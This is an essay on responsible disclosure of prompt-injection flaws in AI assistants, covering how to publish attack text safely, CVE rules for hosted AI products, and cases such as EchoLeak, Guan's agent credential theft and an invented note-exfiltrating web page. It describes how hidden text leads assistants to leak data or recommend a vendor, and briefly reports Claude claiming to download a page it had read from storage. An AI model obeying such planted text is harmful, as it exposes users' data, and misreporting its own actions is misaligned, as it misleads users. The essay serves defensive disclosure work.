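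In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding the string to every page of a blog out of annoyance at AI-written spam. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside code formatting, which is how a technical article would normally display it. One commenter complained that publishing the trick would lead somebody to filter the string out, and Aphyr pointed out that Anthropic's own documentation printed it.

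Some articles on prompt injection deliberately include a working instruction. Braun's *Prompt Injections and a demo* opens with a visible request for AI systems to answer in hexadecimal, which most people cannot read, and to do the same for later questions. Braun invites readers to try an AI summary only in a postscript, and says the result would have been gibberish when he wrote the article in 2024. An article by Bugcrowd, the bounty platform, has a visible line asking AI systems to reply with a fixed boast instead of a summary. Both instructions are harmless, but a person who gives such an article to an assistant has not chosen to take part and may never reach the explanation.

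Even a collection of safe tests has this problem. HOL publishes the Canary Commons cases on a single page, so an agent asked to summarise that page reads all the planted instructions together, including those to store a marker in its memory.

An author can also spread an attack by exposing it. Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* reprints the hidden text from a report by the company RWA.io as ordinary text, where other AI assistants can read it. The hidden text asked AI systems to recommend RWA.io. Pilsoo Kim, of the Korea Financial Telecommunications & Clearings Institute, found it and alerted Turrin. The company said it had not known about the text. Turrin gave the report to four assistants and asked which platform was the leading one. Two named RWA.io without comment, Claude named it but warned about the hidden text, and Gemini named another platform. Turrin did not test a copy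 without the hidden text, and an assistant might well name RWA.io after reading the company's own report even if nothing were hidden in it.

### Images, broken-up text and quotation marks

Unit 42 shows most of its collected payloads as screenshots. This keeps them out of the article's text, but an assistant that can read images may still read them. Willison describes a demonstration by Brave in which Perplexity's browser followed instructions in a screenshot that were too faint for a person to see. Unit 42 implicitly acknowledges this problem by also asking AI agents, in its notice to them, not to extract text from the images.

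Screenshots also cause trouble for blind readers, who depend on the text description attached to each image. The description of one Unit 42 screenshot repeats the whole payload, which puts it back into the page. Another describes only a line of green text inside a comment, so a blind reader learns nothing from it about what the attacker wanted. A better description would summarize the payload's instructions without quoting them.

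Publishing the attack text as an image also makes research harder to find and repeat. Check Point Research discovered malware containing a prompt injection and printed the prompt as text so that anyone searching for it would find the article. Someone who retypes a prompt from a screenshot can easily miss an invisible character or a line break that affects the result.

The practice of breaking up attack text comes from defanging, in which security researchers alter a malicious address so that nobody opens it by accident, for instance by writing "[.]" in place of each dot. *Safe and Reversible Sharing of Malicious URLs and Indicators* (Grimminck, 2026) proposes a consistent way to do this. It is a draft, not an internet standard, and it requires that people can still recognise the address and that software can restore it.

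Defanging works for addresses because a browser needs the exact syntax. A language model can often read a sentence with stray characters, and Unit 42 found attackers exploiting this by splitting up their payloads to get past simple filters. Screen readers may also turn broken-up text into meaningless syllables. It makes sense to defang a real attacker's address inside a payload but leave the sentences around it alone. In her own examples, the researcher can use an address ending in ".invalid".

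Quotation marks are the least disruptive option, since they keep the text searchable and accessible, but there is little evidence that they stop a model from following the instructions inside them. Language Log's *Prompt Injections into ChatGPT* shows the well-known translation attack from 2022 with the injected sentence after a ">", the sign email programs put before quoted text, and GPT-3 obeyed it anyway. Newer models may do better. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes a test of whether models can distinguish a quoted instruction from a real one, but the pilot had only 18 items, and quotation was one theme among several. Attackers can add quotation marks too, so a model that ignored everything inside them would be easy to confuse in other ways.

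The researcher can avoid much of the difficulty by describing the attack in reported speech. "The attacker used hidden text to ask the assistant to open an address" contains no command but gives readers the information they need. The exact words can go in a separate file for anyone who needs them, and an assistant summarising the article won't see them unless it also opens that file. A modern model is unlikely to mistake reported speech for an instruction, though nobody seems to have measured how much safer it is.

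### The recipe page in print

The recipe page's wording is ordinary, so it would be of little use to attackers or to defenders writing detection rules. In this invented case, the vendor has closed the route, but the researcher has not tested other assistants. She therefore publishes the route and a marker version of the text, and keeps the original for security teams. A real article would name the product.

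> In December 2026 I found that a web page could make a browser assistant send out a note from its user's account. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. Version 4.2 sent the note in 26 of 40 trials. I reported this on 2 December, and on 7 January 2027 the company released version 4.3, which no longer opens addresses containing account data.
>
> I repeated the test on version 4.3. No data left the account in 40 trials, so the original text could still succeed up to about 7% of the time, at 95% confidence. Ten new wordings, an image and a clickable link also failed.
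>
> The assistant still obeys hidden text. I made a harmless version of the page in which the text asks for the phrase "purple lentil seven" at the end of the summary. Version 4.3 added the phrase in 30 of 40 trials, which gives a range of 60% to 86%. You can download this version and open it from your own computer, using an empty test account. The file contains text written for AI systems.
>
> I have not printed the original text because other assistants may have the same weakness. Their security teams can ask me for it at lentil-test@example.org. I will decide by 30 June 2027 whether to publish it. The original page has been offline since 18 December, but archives may have copies, so please do not open one with an AI assistant.
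>
> Marta Lindqvist

The marker result shows that the assistant has lost one way to leak data but still follows instructions in web pages, a fact the vendor's announcement might leave out. Readers can check this with the download. To check the original leak, they would need the old version and the withheld text, so they have to rely on her figures and on any security team that repeats the test.

She can also test the article itself on the day of publication, when its contents are no longer secret, by asking several assistants to summarise it. An assistant that mentions the phrase while describing the experiment is working correctly. If one simply adds the phrase to the end of its summary, she should move the phrase to the separate file.

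The page itself should stay offline, since the article would send new readers and their assistants to it. Removing the hidden text in December also leaves time for old copies to disappear from assistants' storage. Aphyr found that Claude often read a stored copy of a page while saying it was downloading the page. Aphyr expected changes to take a few days to reach Claude. Before publishing, the researcher can use an empty test account to ask a few assistants what is at the old address. She should use the exact address, because even a small addition may make the assistant fetch a fresh copy, which would hide the fact that an old one is still stored.

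The article will go out of date as products change. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, handles this well with a notice at the top that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026 and that the page remains for historical interest. The researcher can add a similar dated notice if the vendor stops the assistant from obeying the marker version, or if somebody finds a way to reopen the route.

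## Issuing identifiers and warning users

The researcher's article will reach people who follow security news, but most users of the browser assistant will never see it. With ordinary software, a vendor reaches many more customers through a CVE and an advisory. Both work best when customers have a copy of the product that they can update, but users of an AI assistant that runs on the vendor's servers often don't.

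### What a CVE sets in motion

If the photo viewer's flaw has a CVE, a company can find out that it is at risk without having heard of the researcher. Its vulnerability scanner compares the viewer's version on each computer with the affected versions in the CVE record and lists the computers that need the patch.

The same process works for AI products that people install. On 23 June 2026, CVE-2026-54316 was published for Anthropic's Claude Code. Planted text could make the agent send data out through a website it was allowed to contact without asking the user. The record lists every version from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 as affected.

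Other organisations then pass such records on. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists the flaw in a database used to scan the packages a software project depends on. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* describes it for the company's customers, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) for readers of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A developer could learn from any of these that they needed to update.

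### Products without a version number

A customer of a hosted assistant usually cannot see which version is running. The vendor changes the software on its own servers for everyone at once, so a scanner on the customer's network has nothing to inspect. Replacing the model can also make an assistant more vulnerable, as happened with Google's Jules.

For years the CVE rules excluded most flaws in hosted services. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 rule allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it. Vendors reasoned that customers with nothing to install needed no further information. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (June 2024) announced that the company would issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers did not need to act.

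The current rules support that policy. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, an organisation that assigns CVE identifiers (a CNA) should disclose a flaw and assign it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor has to act or assess the risk. CNAs are often vendors assigning identifiers to flaws in their own products. They may not refuse an identifier solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI.

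The rules also let a record identify an affected product by dates, which helps when the product has no version number. A company that knows an assistant was vulnerable from 3 March to 9 June can search its own logs for that period. If the record contains only the product's name, the company won't know which dates to search.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents and email. According to the official record, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), an outsider could use "Ai command injection" to make Copilot disclose information. Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June, with a link to its advisory. The CVE Program later added a link to an account of the flaw by the security company Aim.

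exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's notice, explains that the company had already fully mitigated the flaw, so customers had nothing to install, and that Microsoft issued the CVE only for transparency. The record has the tag that the rules now require for products that exist only as hosted services.

Publishing the record was still worthwhile. It gave customers, journalists and researchers a shared name for the flaw, and companies deciding whether to connect Copilot to confidential files could learn from it that this kind of leak had happened. But the affected-version field contains only a dash, and the record lists no dates of exposure, so a customer looking for stolen data would not know how far back to search.

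Such records also take up people's time. Red Hat, for example, published a machine-readable entry listing one of its products as not affected by EchoLeak. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that some customers would not want to spend time on flaws that required no action from them, so it added a column to its security guide showing whether customers needed to act. This is better than publishing nothing, because each customer can decide what to ignore.

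The severity score is harder to use. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easy an attack is to carry out with how much damage it does. They agreed that the attack was easy, giving it 3.9 for exploitability, and that it could expose a lot of confidential data.

They disagreed about two other questions. Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond Copilot itself, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and that the attacker could also alter some data. The database's analysts judged that neither was true. With the figures in the record, the two calculations are:

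> Scope unchanged: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5
>
> Scope changed: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3, rounded up to one decimal place

The second number in each sum is the impact. The change of scope accounts for most of the gap, since it would raise 7.5 to 8.6 even if the attacker couldn't alter anything. It is hard to say where Copilot ends, because it exists to read data from other programs. The difference between 7.5 and 9.3 is therefore not a disagreement about what an attacker could steal.

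### Three bounties and no advisory

Three vendors handled a similar flaw much more quietly. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) reported that outsiders could make AI agents on GitHub reveal their projects' access keys. Aonan Guan found the problem in an Anthropic product, then confirmed it in products from Google and GitHub with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

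| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
| Early response | Asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive data | Accepted the report | Closed the report as a known issue that staff could not reproduce |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Remedy | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
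| CVE or advisory when Guan published | None | None | None |

Google's payment was almost certainly $1,337. Guan's own post gives that figure, as do SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, although The Next Web called the amount undisclosed.

Anthropic received the report in October 2025. In November it raised the vulnerability's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the $100 bounty, which looks very low for that score. GitHub reopened its case after Guan sent evidence that GitHub's software was supposed to prevent the leak, and paid in March. By the time Guan published on 15 April, Anthropic had known about the problem for about six months.

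Guan told Lyons that some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning they had set their projects to keep using one release. Without an advisory, they might never learn that they needed to change releases. Guan did not say how many users were pinned, and none of the vendors answered Lyons's questions.

This complaint applies mainly to the Anthropic and Google products, because Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own infrastructure and GitHub can change it for everyone. Copilot Agent's users had nothing to update, but they still had a reason to want an advisory, which can tell people to look for past damage. Guan advised them to check whether they had already given the agent tasks that contained hidden text.

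Anthropic's best defence is that its product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", as it told Guan, and that its documentation tells people to use the product only on trusted contributions. A company might reasonably decline to call something a flaw if it never promised to prevent it. But Anthropic updated that documentation after receiving the report, and people who had already installed the product had little reason to reread it. Anthropic had also scored the problem as critical, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as expected behaviour.

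GitHub called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", which may explain why it had no quick remedy but not why there was no warning. The CVE Program tells CNAs to assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. Before 15 April, a vendor might fairly have worried that a warning would help attackers find an unfixed flaw. Once Guan's article was public, withholding a warning mostly kept the information from customers who had not read the article.

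The fixes left some risk that an advisory could have explained. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's new instructions did not reduce what its agent could do, and that the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle if reworded. Guan had not tried a full bypass after Anthropic's fix, so the claim about Anthropic's product is an informed judgement.

### What the vendors published afterwards

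Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI on 24 April, nine days after Guan's article. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, rates the flaw 10, the highest possible score, and describes tighter limits on which project folders and tools the agent trusts. The copy of the advisory in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* also includes the kind of notice Guan had asked for, encouraging people who pin a version to upgrade and review their settings.

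The notice does not appear to be about Guan's flaw, though. Google credited other researchers, and the later CVE record, the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), concerns a malicious configuration file that let an attacker run code before the agent's protections started. Limiting the agent's tools may also make Guan's attack harder, but neither notice confirms this.

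CVE-2026-12537 came out on 24 June, two months after the advisory. The advisory had a GitHub identifier in the meantime, so scanners using GitHub's data could already have found it, but a company whose tools looked only for CVE numbers would have waited until June. The delay mattered less than having no notice at all, but a vendor can easily avoid it by reserving the CVE number before publishing, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

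Anthropic's CVE of 23 June covers a different flaw from the one Guan reported. It concerns a website on Claude Code's list of approved addresses and has a medium score of 6.0. Guan's flaw, which Anthropic scored 9.4, had no CVE when he published. The two scores may come from different versions of CVSS, but the gap is wide enough to show that a product's CVE list can leave out its most serious problems.

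One CVE can also make a set of fixes look simpler than it was. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), reporting on research presented in August, lists CVE-2026-54316 beside attacks that ran code and stole credentials through Claude Code, for which Anthropic released several patches. The official CVE record describes only a data leak. Someone who installed version 2.1.163 and assumed everything was fixed might still lack another patch.

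### How the rules apply to prompt injection

The CVE Program has been working on more specific guidance. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* dates the program's AI working group to August 2024, and the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record that the group drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive CVEs. The group thought most problems arise in applications rather than in the models. This fits the recipe page example, where the vendor closed the leak by changing the assistant, while its model continued to follow instructions in hidden text.

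The general CVE rules already cover how many CVEs to assign when one attack works on many products. Products that share the faulty code share one CVE. If the fault lies in how each product uses something else, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own CVE, unless there is no safe way to use it, in which case they all share one.

The better reading of the CVE rules is that designers can use a language model more safely by limiting what it can reach, even if they can't stop it from obeying planted text. A browser assistant that lets account data leak should therefore have its own CVE number. A vendor could argue instead that no safe way to use a language model exists, which would put every prompt injection under one CVE, but that record would be useless because it would apply to nearly every AI product and never change. The rules also call for separate numbers when a CNA is uncertain.

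Under another rule, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection method is normally not a vulnerability, although there are exceptions, such as when the method is fundamentally ineffective. A researcher who evades a filter by rewording a payload may therefore receive no CVE for that alone. She has a much stronger case if she shows that the payload causes data to leave the account, because that is a security impact regardless of how the filter performed.

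The rules also allow a CNA to recognise a new vulnerability in an old product when circumstances change, such as when faster computers make once-secure encryption breakable. A more capable model that follows text its predecessor ignored seems a close parallel, although the rules do not mention it. A vendor that had rejected a report because the attack failed could issue a CVE if the attack worked after the vendor changed the model.

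Finding these flaws in a database is still difficult. MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), gained a category for prompt injection, CWE-1427, which MITRE staff were still revising in 2026. EchoLeak's record does not use this category. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the flaw was first listed under command injection, and Microsoft's current record uses a broader category for injection of any kind. The Claude Code record uses three categories: an overly permissive list of approved inputs, the exposure of sensitive data and a covert channel.

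Anthropic's choice makes sense because the approved list was the part its engineers could fix. But a record may name more than one weakness, so Anthropic could also have listed prompt injection (CWE-1427). Because it didn't, anyone who counts prompt injections by searching for that identifier will miss both flaws.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic can now issue CVEs for some flaws that their models find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which sets the terms of this six-month trial, bars them from assigning CVEs to flaws in the products of vendors that are themselves CNAs. The trial will probably produce many more CVE records, but it gives the recipe-page researcher no new place to report a prompt injection.

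### When the vendor will not issue a CVE

A researcher whose vendor refuses to assign a number has more options than Guan's case suggests. If the vendor is a CNA, it normally has the first chance to assign one. Once the flaw is public, the vendor loses that chance if it declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours. A supervising organisation, called a Root, must then decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign the number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

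The CVE Program's list of changes for August 2026 does not include this procedure, so it was probably available in April too. Neither Guan's post nor the press accounts mention anyone using it. A researcher who expects a refusal can request a CVE number before publishing, save the reply, and send it to the Root on the day her article appears.

The August rules added some protection against confidentiality clauses. A CNA must now offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict assigning and publishing it. A vendor that accepts requests only through a bounty with a strict non-disclosure agreement gives up its right to the first chance to assign the CVE. The rules do not release a researcher from an agreement she has already signed, so she should request the CVE through the unrestricted route before joining the bounty.

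### An advisory for the recipe page

In the invented case, the fix is in version 4.3 of a browser extension, so the CVE record can list the affected versions as usual. It should not carry the tag for hosted services, because users have to install the update. If the vendor had fixed the leak on its servers instead, the record would have to include the dates.

The score would be less informative. Even if the vendor's analysts agree that an attacker could read any connected note but not change anything, the score depends on how they classify the attack. Under the version of CVSS used for EchoLeak, the flaw scores 7.5 if asking for a summary does not count as user interaction and 6.5 if it does. Counting a change of scope would raise those scores to 8.6 and 7.4. CVSS also has no field for the share of attempts that succeed, so the 26 successes in 40 trials belong in the text.

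The vendor can publish this advisory on 11 January 2027, the same day as the researcher's article. The identifier begins with CVE-1900, a prefix the CVE Program reserves for examples.

> **A web page could make the assistant send out your notes (CVE-1900-0042).** Between 14 September 2026 and 7 January 2027, a web page could make our browser assistant send notes from your account to a stranger. This could happen if you used version 4.0, 4.1 or 4.2, had connected your notes, and asked the assistant about a page that contained hidden instructions. You would probably have seen a normal answer. On 7 January we released version 4.3, which no longer opens addresses that contain data from your account. Most browsers install it automatically, and you can check the number under "About" in the assistant's menu. If you cannot update, please disconnect your notes in the settings. If your connected notes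 contained passwords or access codes, please change them. Our records of the assistant's actions begin on 2 November 2026. Since then, the only leaks we have found came from the researcher's tests and our own. We do not know whether anyone used the flaw before that date. The assistant can still follow instructions hidden in a web page, and these may change what it tells you, so please check important facts on the page itself. We will update this notice if a change to the assistant or its model makes the leak possible again. For security teams, we also report that the original attack worked in 26 of 40 trials on version 4.2 and in none of 40 on version 4.3. The second result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%. Marta Lindqvist reported this flaw on 2 December 2026.

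The researcher knows that her attack worked on 1 December, but only the vendor can say when the assistant first became able to open addresses containing account data. She should ask for that date while the two sides are agreeing on the text. She should also ask how long the vendor keeps its records and whether it can preserve them, because routine deletion may erase the evidence during the embargo.

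The vendor will probably object to the paragraph about the remaining risk, since it may read like an admission that the repair failed. Without it, though, users could assume that version 4.3 is safe against hidden text in general. The paragraph also protects the vendor, because if someone later reports that the assistant still obeys a marker phrase, the vendor will already have disclosed that risk.

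The CVE record, like the advisory, should omit the hidden text. Other organisations copy the description into their own databases, as GitLab and INCIBE did with almost all the technical detail in Claude Code's record. A payload in the description would soon appear on many sites that AI security tools read, and the vendor could not remove it from all of them.

Security staff read advisory pages, but few ordinary users of a browser assistant will. The vendor knows which users had connected their notes, so it can email them and show a warning in the assistant. The in-product warning should be fixed text, not generated by the model, because a model that follows hidden instructions might omit it.
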